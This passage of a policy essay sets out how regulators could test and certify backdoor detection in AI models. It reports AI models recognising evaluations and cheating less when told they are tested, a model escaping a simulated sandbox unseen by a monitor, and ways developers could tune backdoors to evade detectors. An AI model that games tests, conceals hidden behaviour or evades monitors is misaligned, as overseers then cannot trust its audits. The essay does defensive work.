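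The homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered retraining for screeners and new tests of their equipment. In 2017 ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in another round of covert tests. This figure may not be comparable with the earlier 96%, because the public does not know how many attempts the testers made or whether the items were equally well hidden.

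Covert tests measure how screeners perform when they do not know they are being tested. A regulator could test backdoor auditors the same way by occasionally including a model with a planted backdoor among their real jobs. Treutlein and colleagues hid from their reviewer which models were sabotaged, but he knew he was taking part in a test. A fully covert test would be harder with frontier models, because there are so few that an auditor would notice an unfamiliar one. The regulator would need a developer to supply an altered copy of a model the auditor was expecting.

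The TSA's secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a smuggler who knew that screeners rarely find a certain item in a certain place would hide it there. But secrecy also keeps passengers from knowing whether the checkpoints meet their own standard, and in 2015 they found out only through a leak. A backdoor regulator could publish the pass mark and whether each auditor met it, while keeping the planted models secret. The case for secrecy is strongest for results on individual backdoor families, because an attacker could use them to pick a family that auditors often miss.

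### The missing population of real backdoors

All four fields can base their tests partly on knowledge of what they are trying to detect. Engineers have broken parts to study, and the FDA can require a study of patients from several places. The IAEA knows how much plutonium a bomb needs, and airport testers can copy weapons that police have seized. Few backdoors have been confirmed, however, so a tester has to guess what attackers would build, and a high score may only show that the auditor made the same guess.

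Smuggling and nuclear diversion are the closest parallels, because people plan them to avoid detection. But even a clever smuggler has to carry something that explodes or cuts, and a scanner can look for its density or chemistry. Backdoors share no physical property that a test could look for. The pass marks of 90% for cracks and 99% for HIV are therefore poor precedents for backdoors, though the methods behind them are worth copying.

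| Field | Required detection rate | Confidence | How testers check it | Why that number | Does the target adapt? | What a backdoor rule can borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft cracks (NASA) | 90% at a stated crack size | 95% | Specimens with known cracks, or 29 finds out of 29 | Apparently convention; parts must survive a missed crack | No | A stated target, and limits on the damage from a miss |
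| Laboratory HIV tests (FDA) | 99% | Lower end of a 95% interval | Clinical study at several sites | Approved tests already achieved it | Mutates, but not by design | A pass mark on the lower bound |
| Home COVID-19 tests (FDA) | Above 70% | Lower end of a two-sided 95% interval | Ordinary users, compared with a laboratory test | Precautions such as repeat tests make up for misses | Mutates, but not by design | Weaker claims for weaker methods, and retests for new variants |
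| Nuclear material (IAEA) | Varies by state, not public | Not public | Inspections, including random samples of an inventory | Tied to the material for one bomb and the time to make it | Yes | A defined harm and a deadline |
| Airport checkpoints (TSA) | Secret | Secret | Undercover testers with mock weapons | Secret | Yes | Planted tests that the auditor does not expect |

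## When the developer adapts to the audit

*AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) compares AI models that behave differently under test to diesel cars sold by Volkswagen, whose software recognised an official emissions test and temporarily switched the car to a low-emission mode. The laboratory readings were accurate for that mode, but the cars did not normally use it on the road. Researchers found the difference in emissions by measuring exhaust in ordinary driving.

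A developer who knows how a backdoor audit works can exploit it. The detection rate comes from models with backdoors planted by testers who had no stake in getting them past the auditor. A developer with something to hide can run the detector in private, change the model until the detector no longer flags it, and then submit it. An audit that finds 95% of the planted backdoors might find almost none of that developer's, even if the testers made no mistakes.

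### Three kinds of developer

An honest developer can unknowingly submit a backdoored model because an outsider poisoned its data or an employee tampered with the weights. The developer wants the audit to find any backdoor and will hand over records and earlier versions of the model. The detection rate is most meaningful in this case. The attacker may have picked a type of backdoor that the method handles badly, but an outsider usually gets one try and never sees the audit's results. An insider is more dangerous because a company may well run the auditor's tools before submitting a model, and an employee with access to those tools can practise evading them.

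A careless developer with nothing to hide treats the audit as one more benchmark. When the scanner flags a model, the engineers retrain it with slightly different settings and submit whichever version passes. If the flag was correct and the poisoned data is still in the training set, they may simply have picked a version whose backdoor the scanner misses. The detection rate applied to their first submission, but it no longer applies once they choose a version because it passed. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 considers the same danger for the company's own checks on that model and concludes that it is small.

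Against a concealing developer, who knows about the backdoor and wants to keep it, the detection rate on fixed plants is at best an upper bound. A method that misses 40% of backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade it is unlikely to do better against a developer who is, but a method that misses only 5% could still fail completely against the same developer. The developer's assurances don't help either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models is low, which may well be true, but a company that had engineered such misalignment would make the same claim.

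A regulator usually can't tell which of these developers has submitted a model. To protect against the concealing developer, it needs evidence from people who tried to beat the audit.

### The 2022 evasion contest

The best public evidence of that kind is still a 2022 contest described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023). In its "evasive" track, each team trained 200 small image classifiers with backdoors that had to work on more than 97% of triggered images. The organisers ran three existing detectors on the classifiers and scored each team by the highest ROC-AUC that any detector achieved, with the lowest score winning.

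The best detector's ROC-AUC was 0.94 against ordinary backdoors and 0.74 against harder-to-detect ones built by the organisers. It fell to 0.49, 0.53 and 0.54 against the top three teams' backdoors, which is about the level of guessing.

The scoring rule was slightly flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, where an auditor could beat guessing by reversing the detectors' verdicts. The third detector's result is more worrying because it did no better than chance against the winning entries, even though the organisers had retrained it on each team's own backdoored classifiers.

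In the final round, the organisers used one of the three best evasion methods to build a new set of 1,000 classifiers, half of them backdoored, and invited teams to detect the backdoors. Three well-known detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60. Two teams' new detectors scored a perfect 1.00, and a third scored 0.997. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades every existing detector may still be easy for a new one to detect.

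That is encouraging, but the detecting teams went last and knew that the backdoors came from a new method. One of the perfect detectors was a classifier trained on the networks' weights, and training it required labelled examples. An auditor facing a developer's secret method has no examples and may not know that the method exists. The networks were also tiny by today's standards, and the evasive ones only recognised handwritten digits.

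Later work on language models has mostly shown that small adaptations can be enough to evade detection. Yan and colleagues defeated a detector by changing ordinary training settings, and AuditBench's agent often failed on models whose only defence was training not to confess. No published contest has tested whether well-funded teams can beat a current audit of a frontier model.

A regulator could still catch a backdoor after approval by requiring developers to deposit a sealed copy of every approved model, then rescanning the whole archive whenever someone invents a better detector. A backdoor that evades the 2026 audit would then also have to evade the audits of 2027 and 2028. This helps most with hosted models, because the developer can still withdraw them.

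### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

If certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold, some backdoors will escape detection no matter how much research is done, despite what the final round might suggest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first considers an auditor who can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. It proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that this auditor cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature without the secret key. Even an auditor who has seen the backdoor used cannot work out how to trigger it on a new input.

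The second result is stronger, because the auditor also has the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple types of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that:

- the attacker controls the random numbers used in training
- the auditor has realistic computing power, so that the time an audit takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size
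- certain mathematical problems, about lattices for one type of model and about patterns hidden in random data for the other, are as hard as researchers believe.

Under these assumptions, every feasible detector satisfies:

detection rate − false positive rate ≈ 0

A detector that flags 5% of clean models will also flag about 5% of models with this kind of backdoor, so a clean result doesn't change the odds that a model has one. A larger audit budget would not help unless the auditors could solve one of the hard problems.

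No one has shown that an attacker has built an undetectable backdoor into a commercial model. But *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory behind such backdoors from simple classifiers to neural networks and language models. A regulator should therefore never describe a detection rate as covering every backdoor a developer could build.

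Three later results show where the defender has a better chance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender sees one particular input and must decide whether it is a trigger. This is closer to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it before release. The defender learns from the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs what it ought to do with the suspect one, then checks whether it does that. With unlimited computing, the chance of success is roughly:

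1 − constant × V × ε

Here ε is the share of inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible that type of model is. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch this way because it contaminates fewer of the ordinary inputs the defender learns from. With realistic computing power, the defence works for any type of model that can be learned efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, it fails for the broadest class, which is all programs of manageable size. The result also depends on the trigger being random, because attackers who could choose it freely could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

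Another approach is to remove backdoors without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. Each question is random on its own, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer to x + y. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the process and taking the most common result gives the right sum.

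A similar trick provably works on models whose correct answers come close to certain simple mathematical functions. Writing software and answering legal questions are nothing like computing those functions, so we can still only hope that the trick will work for language models.

The most recent result, from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), is good news for honest developers. It covers attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned training examples, meaning the answers the examples teach. If training can teach a model the rule for what counts as a trigger, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn that rule by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

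Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from noticing that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of the trigger at work, which an auditor starting from nothing does not have. The result does not cover attackers who write to the weights or control the randomness of training. A developer hiding a backdoor always has that access, though an outsider who can only poison web pages may not.

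### Models that recognise an audit

A model may adapt to the audit even if its developer does not. The better it is at detecting tests, the more reliably its sleeper behaviour can stay hidden until deployment.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found early signs of this ability in Llama 3.3 70B. The model's internal activity differs between test prompts and prompts from real use, and current safety tests register there as tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, now sees signs of the ability in what models write. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*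 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

It is harmless for a model to consider whether it is being tested if it then behaves as it would anyway. There is less evidence that its behaviour changes. Anthropic looked for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice by the model, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The company gave little idea of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

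*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a coding problem with an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The work took a couple of days and the post calls it tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. An auditor who ran the task five times would have an 87% chance of seeing cheating at least once if the rate were 34%, but only a 30% chance if it were 7%.

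This problem affects audits that rely on talking to the model much more than those that analyse its weights, since weight analysis needs no prompts that the model could recognise as a test. For conversational audits, the tester should plant some backdoors that stay inactive whenever the prompt looks like a test, and the auditor should use prompts taken from real work. Apollo Research (2026) notes that auditors now detect test awareness mainly by reading a model's written reasoning, and expects more capable models to be better at concealing it. An auditor who sees only final answers has even less evidence of test awareness.

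Monitoring after release, the usual fallback for a missed backdoor, is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, with its safeguards switched off, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, but 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The report describes some of the decline in monitorability as faster than expected.

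### Twenty attempts at a 95% audit

An audit that catches a backdoored model 95% of the time lets it through 5% of the time. If the developer can submit 20 versions and the results are independent, the audit catches all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance that at least one backdoored version passes is therefore 64%. For a detection rate D and k attempts, the chance is:

1 − Dᵏ

| Detection rate | One attempt | Five attempts | 20 attempts |
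|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

To keep the chance of a backdoor getting through at least once in 20 attempts at 5%, the audit would need a detection rate of 99.7%. Showing that rate with confidence would take more than 1,000 models with planted backdoors.

Retries also make a pass weaker evidence that a model is clean. With a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, a pass on the only attempt divides the odds of a backdoor by 19. If the developer has up to 20 attempts and reports only that the model passed, a clean model will almost certainly pass, and a backdoored one will pass 64% of the time. The pass then divides the odds by only about 1.6.

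Real attempts are not independent. Versions trained on the same poisoned data will often share whatever gave the first one away, so a developer that makes changes without knowing what the detector caught will do worse than the table suggests. A developer that learns from each rejection may do much better. If it has its own copy of the detector, it can test thousands of versions before submitting one that passes, and the regulator will not see the failed attempts.

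### When cheating stops paying

So far the detection rate has measured how many backdoors the audit stops, but it can also discourage a developer from planting one. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), a paper on checking compliance with formal agreements, inspections deter violations when the inspected party expects to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them.

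Let G be what the developer gains if a backdoored model passes, and F what it loses if the audit catches the model. (F here is a loss, not the false positive rate.) The expected profit from cheating is:

(1 − D) × G − D × F

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when:

D > G ÷ (G + F)

Suppose a developer could make $3 billion from a model that secretly steers business customers towards its own products, but would lose $20 billion in fines and contracts if caught. The scheme would lose money on average if the chance of detection were above 3 ÷ 23, or about 13%, so even a poor audit would be enough to deter it.

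That figure is too optimistic, because a regulator that catches the backdoor must still prove who planted it, and the developer can blame a hacker or an accident of training. If the regulator could prove intent only one time in ten, the expected loss would be $2 billion and the threshold would rise to 60%. If a flagged developer faced only a delay costing $20 million and could then try again, the threshold would be 99.3%. Allowing retries without a further penalty therefore removes the deterrent as well as weakening the test.

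D in the formula is also the detection rate for the backdoor this developer would build after adapting to the audit. A method that finds 95% of fixed planted backdoors but only 10% of this developer's adapted ones does not deter the developer at a threshold of 60%, or even at 13%.

A foreign intelligence service wants access more than money, and its officers may never face a court, so F is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. A small company cannot lose more than it is worth, so if the developer in the example were worth $500 million, the threshold would be at least 86%. An honest developer with a compromised model is not cheating, and a heavy fine would give it a reason to hide what it finds, so regulators should penalize developers for concealing a backdoor rather than for having been attacked.

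Raising the fine may also achieve less than the formula implies. In Spengler's account of the economics of crime, Becker argued that the best deterrent combines the highest penalty with the least effort on detection. Tsebelis replied that inspectors respond to incentives too, and that when they do, a higher penalty need not reduce offending. A regulator that trusted large fines to keep developers honest might cut its audit budget, and developers would notice. It can avoid this by committing in advance to fully audit every model the rule covers.

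### Making the audit harder to beat

Secret planted backdoors that the regulator replaces regularly are the best remedy when a careless developer or an auditing firm has tuned its tools to the test. TrojAI's sealed test sets served this purpose. Secret backdoors do much less against a developer who is hiding a backdoor, because that developer needs to evade the detector, regardless of which models were used to score it. To catch such developers, the regulator should keep at least one detection method that developers cannot run themselves. However, honest developers then cannot use that method to check their own models, and the secret may leak.

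Any rule should limit resubmissions, which takes little effort. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) page, teams in the evasive track could make five submissions a day during the practice phase, or up to 450 over 90 days, but only five in total during the test phase. By then the winning teams had learned how to beat the detectors, so a limit that applies only to the official test comes too late. What the developer learns from each attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. Avenhaus, who has applied inspection games to ticket checks and arms control, finds that the best plan for repeated inspections depends heavily on what the inspected party learns from them.

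An audit that detects 95% of backdoored models will let one through about 10% of the time if the developer gets two attempts. The regulator should count attempts by training data and base model, since a developer could otherwise rename the model and start again. After a flag, the developer should have to explain the cause before resubmitting. An honest developer needs to know what the auditor found in order to fix it, but a dishonest one could use those details to hide the backdoor better. Giving the details to an independent investigator first seems a fair compromise.

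An independent red team, paid to get backdoored models past the audit, can measure detection against a developer who adapts, which fixed plants cannot. Suppose four researchers with three months and $500,000 of computing get six of ten models through. The detection rate against that team is 40%, whatever the rate on fixed plants. The team will improve with practice, so if five of the six successes came in the last five attempts, 40% is too high. The result also holds only for that budget, and a state could spend a thousand times more. The regulator should therefore publish the budget with the rate, choose the team itself, and pay it more for each success. It should keep the team's methods confidential because they could help real attackers. Mazeika and colleagues restricted their evasive track to toy-sized networks partly for that reason.

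Training records let the regulator check how a developer made the model as well as how it behaves. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove mathematically that it had followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers supplied by the verifier. This would block their strongest attack, which requires the trainer to control the randomness. But producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and the method suits a contractor following a fixed procedure better than a frontier developer, which designs its own.

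The regulator could save compute by rerunning only a random sample of the logged training segments and comparing the results. If the developer had tampered with 100 of 10,000 segments, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 3%. The regulator should always check the starting point, because a single change to the random numbers there could be enough to plant a backdoor. Honest developers gain the most from good records, because they can use them to trace a poisoned document or an unexplained change to the weights. A developer concealing a backdoor may forge its records, though forging a consistent set is harder than deleting one file.

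Whistleblowers can reveal a backdoor that no detector would find. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* accepts that audits may miss a secret loyalty but considers the problem very tractable because there are many other countermeasures. Protecting employees who report is among the most promising, since someone has to plant the backdoor and others may notice. The law should let employees report directly and confidentially to the regulator, even if their contracts forbid it.

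Suppose ten people know about a backdoor and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it before release. The chance that at least one does is 65%. Adding an audit with only a 10% chance of finding the backdoor raises the chance of catching the developer to 69%, above the 60% threshold in the example. An employee's account is also the best evidence of intent, so it would increase the expected penalty. If only two people know, the combined chance falls to 27%, and the developer may again expect to gain from cheating.

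## Writing the requirement and the certificate

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois specify how many backdoors an audit must find. They mostly require developers to have procedures, and let the developer or its auditor decide what is good enough. A regulator that wants a minimum detection rate will have to write its own clause.

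### What the law asks for

The EU comes closest to naming backdoors. *Article 15* of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to include, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Makers must declare how accurate their systems are, but not how well they detect poisoning, and the European Commission only has to encourage benchmark development. The general duty to resist tampering concerns "unauthorised third parties", which fits an outside attacker better than a developer hiding its own backdoor.

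These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary and lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This includes insiders, but the developer writes the framework and chooses its own risk thresholds. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which could help against a developer that knows about a dangerous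 backdoor and denies it.

Many backdoors would fall outside SB 53. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a backdoor that steers customers towards the developer's products would probably not count. Unauthorised modification of the weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that caught a backdoor before it hurt anyone might not have to report it.

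New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Illinois adds a compulsory audit, which Latham & Watkins (2026) says has no counterpart in California or New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. But there is no generally accepted standard for finding backdoors. The auditor mainly checks that the developer follows its own published framework, so a developer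 whose framework doesn't mention backdoors can pass without anyone looking for one.

A detection rate could still become binding, but only if a developer wrote it into its framework. The developer would then have to meet it, and the auditor would have to check. The penalties are small, however. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which would do little to deter a developer that expected to make $3 billion from a backdoor.

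In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, who propose their own benchmarks and metrics when they apply (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law doesn't require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

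An earlier draft of SB 813, summarised by the California Assembly, would have created a state AI safety commission and let auditors assess models against "an advanced safety standard". The final law does neither, but it still looks like the easiest place to introduce a planted-backdoor test, because the agency must decide which applicants have "demonstrated expertise" and could ask them to prove it on models with planted backdoors.

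Congress is considering three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Another, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and set requirements that vary with the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News).

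A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers can sign a contract by then, but they won't have time to find out whether the auditor can detect a backdoor. The auditors will also have little official guidance. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* calls NIST's risk management framework the only generally recognised one, and that framework is voluntary.

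China has put similar numbers into an AI standard, though for a different problem. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document on generative AI services, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. That test is much easier to build than a backdoor test, because the testers know which topics to ask about.

### Assurance levels and deception

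*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, is the most detailed proposal for frontier AI audits. It defines four assurance levels. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the whole company. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

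A backdoor certificate issued today therefore cannot rule out a backdoor hidden by a determined developer, however well the auditor did on planted models. It should state which of the developer's claims the auditor took on trust, such as that the training records are genuine. Even level 4 would require both a better scanner and trustworthy evidence of how the developer trained the model, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can escape any feasible inspection of the weights.

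Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list the assumptions behind them and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. AI systems change so often that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For backdoors, the most important assumption is that the audited weights are the ones in use.

### Four ways to word the guarantee

Suppose a laboratory tests a detection method on 39 planted backdoors from each of five families. Each lower bound in the table has 99% confidence, so the regulator can be at least 95% confident that all five are true.

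| Backdoor family | Found | Detection rate at least |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase triggers insecure code, through poisoned data | 39 of 39 | 88% |
| A date triggers insecure code, through poisoned data | 37 of 39 | 80% |
| A topic triggers insecure code, through poisoned data | 38 of 39 | 84% |
| A phrase triggers leaked passwords, through poisoned data | 37 of 39 | 80% |
| A phrase triggers insecure code, through edited weights | 30 of 39 | 57% |

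The method also wrongly flags two of 124 clean controls, so its false positive rate is below 5% at 95% confidence. A regulator could accurately describe its performance in four ways.

| Wording | What it promises | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "The method found 181 of 195 planted backdoors (93%)." | What happened in one test | It hides the weak result on edited weights |
| "The method finds at least 80% of backdoors in each of four families, at 95% confidence." | Long-run performance on backdoors like the planted ones | Readers may think the model is 80% likely to be clean |
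| "A clean result divides the odds of a backdoor from these four families by at least 4.75." | How far a clean result should change someone's mind | It assumes that real backdoors are no harder to find than planted ones |
| "A red team with $500,000 of computing got six of ten backdoored models past the audit." | How the method fared against one team that tried to beat it | A weak team would make the audit look strong |

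The observed rate of 93% is the easiest to understand and also the most flattering. It does not show that, in the test, the method found 77% of the backdoors planted by editing the weights, or that it may find only 57% of such backdoors in the long run.

The likelihood ratio is the most useful figure for a buyer who already has an estimate of the risk. After a clean result, a buyer who thought a model had a 1% chance of containing one of these backdoors could lower that estimate to about 1 in 470. But it is easy to misapply the ratio to all backdoors. If half of the backdoors attackers might plant came from families the method never detects, a clean result would divide the overall odds of a backdoor by only about 1.6.

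The red-team result is the only one of the four that involves an opponent who adapts, but it covers just ten models. Catching four of ten supports a detection rate of at least 15%, with 95% confidence, so the result is better used as a warning beside the pass mark than as the pass mark. The lower bound on the detection rate for each family is the best basis for a legal requirement, because a small test or a few easy families cannot inflate it.

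### A model clause

This clause is for coding models used by banks and government agencies. The numbers are examples, and changing the pass mark would change the counts but not the clause's structure.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| A developer may release a covered model only with a current certificate for that exact version. | The developer cannot swap in other weights under the same name. "Version" includes the chat template, where attackers have hidden instructions. |
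| The auditor must use a method that the authority has qualified on planted backdoors in the past 12 months. | The pass mark applies to the method. The certificate applies to the model. |
| The authority publishes the families it tests, and also tests methods on secret families. It may refuse a method that does much worse on the secret ones. | An auditor could otherwise train a tool to find only the published families. |
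| To find a backdoor, the auditor must supply a trigger that produces the hidden behaviour on at least 10% of 200 new prompts, and at least five times as often as in clean controls. | The authority can repeat the result. Part of the planted trigger is enough if it works. |
| A method qualifies for a family if it misses no more than two of 39 planted backdoors. | With five families, this supports a detection rate of at least 80% in every family that passes, at 95% confidence overall. A method with a true rate of 98% has a 96% chance of passing each family. |
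| The method may wrongly flag no more than two of 124 clean controls. | This keeps the false positive rate below 5%. The count includes false alarms from every check in the audit. |
| An inconclusive verdict counts as a miss on a planted model and as a false alarm on a clean control. | An auditor cannot protect its score by refusing to decide. GPT-6 Astra, which called 102 of 103 clean models undetermined, would fail. |
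| The auditor has full weights, training records and 14 days, both in the test and in the real audit. | The detection rate applies only under the conditions of the test. |
| If no qualified method covers a published family, the developer must provide other evidence. | The authority would otherwise have to block every model or ignore the family. |
| A method may take the test once every six months, always on new models, and the authority publishes each result. | Unlimited retakes would let a weak method pass by luck. |
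| A certificate lasts six months, or until an event listed on it occurs. | Attackers and detection methods both change quickly. |

The last line could delay security fixes for hosted models, which developers may update every few weeks, because each update would need a 14-day audit. The authority could let small updates go out after an automated rescan and require a full audit when the certificate expires. It should define "small" itself, since SB 53 leaves each developer to decide whether a change to a model is big enough to require new disclosures.

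### A model certificate

The certificate below is for an imaginary model, audited with the method from the five-family test.

| Certificate | Comment |
|---|---|
| **Model:** Example Coder 3, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files. | The fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single weight. |
| **Result:** The auditor found no backdoor from the families below. The model may still contain one. | A developer that quotes the first sentence must also quote the second. |
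| **Families covered:** Insecure code triggered by a phrase, date or topic, and leaked passwords triggered by a phrase, all through poisoned data. | A buyer worried about secret political loyalties can see that the audit did not cover them. |
| **Definition of a find:** A trigger that works on at least 10% of new prompts. | The detection rate does not apply to backdoors that work less often. |
| **Detection rate:** At least 80% in each family covered, at 95% confidence. | This describes the method's performance on planted backdoors, not the chance that the model is clean. |
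| **False positive rate:** Below 5%, at 95% confidence. | With the detection rate, this lets a buyer work out how much a clean result changes the odds. |
| **Edited weights:** No qualified method. The weights match a copy sealed at the end of training. | This rules out later tampering, but not an edit made before the developer sealed the copy. |
| **Secret families:** The method found 48 of 80 backdoors from four families. | The 60% is a better guide to an unexpected attack, though four families are too few for a useful bound. |
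| **Red team:** Four people with three months and $500,000 of computing got six of ten models past the method. | A state could spend far more. |
| **Access:** Full weights and training records for 14 days. The auditor assumed the records were genuine. | A developer who forged them could have misled the auditor. |
| **Attempts:** First submission using this base model and training data. | A pass on the tenth attempt would be much weaker evidence. |
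| **Dates:** Issued 1 March 2027. Expires 31 August 2027. | The authority can rescan the sealed copy with newer methods before renewal. |
| **New audit required if:** the developer retrains the model or changes its template, someone finds poisoned training data, the developer suffers a security breach, or the method loses its qualification. | Each event undermines something the auditor relied on. A small update needs only a rescan. |

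Most buyers won't read the whole certificate, so the result and the list of families should come first. The developer could keep trade secrets out of the public version but should not be able to remove any of these lines.

### Who runs the test and who pays

The regulator should contract a laboratory that sells neither audits nor AI models to plant the backdoors. NIST did similar work for TrojAI. The regulator should keep the secret models on its own isolated machines and have auditors bring their tools and staff there, so that no copy leaves the building.

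Levi and colleagues note that Illinois's emergency management agency may recover the cost of administering the law by charging each large developer a share. A similar fee could pay for the planted models and the red team.

Illinois and California both allow the developer to pay the auditor, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That removes the most obvious incentive to pass a client, but an auditor who fails one may still lose next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A regulator could collect a fixed fee from the developer and choose the auditor itself.

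They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could run the planted tests. SB 813 already requires California's agency to develop procedures for suspending an auditor. Those procedures must consider conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's competence, which would seem to include a poor score on planted backdoors.

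The rule should also settle in advance what happens after each kind of bad result.

| Result | The model | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor finds a working trigger | The developer holds the release, or suspends a hosted model | An independent investigator traces the cause before the developer resubmits |
| The method flags the model but the auditor finds no trigger | The release waits for up to 14 more days | A second auditor uses a different qualified method |
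| The audit is inconclusive | The model gets no certificate | The auditor gets one extension, after which the authority may allow limited use with human approval of the model's code |
| A method fails requalification | Certificates that rely on it end after 60 days | Another qualified method rescans the sealed copies |

A developer that has found the cause of a backdoor will want to repair the model quickly and get its certificate. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is completely clean. The authority should therefore prefer retraining from a point before the attack to quick fine-tuning. If the poison entered at the start of training, the developer might have to discard the whole model. In that case, it may be reasonable to allow a repaired version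 only for less dangerous uses.

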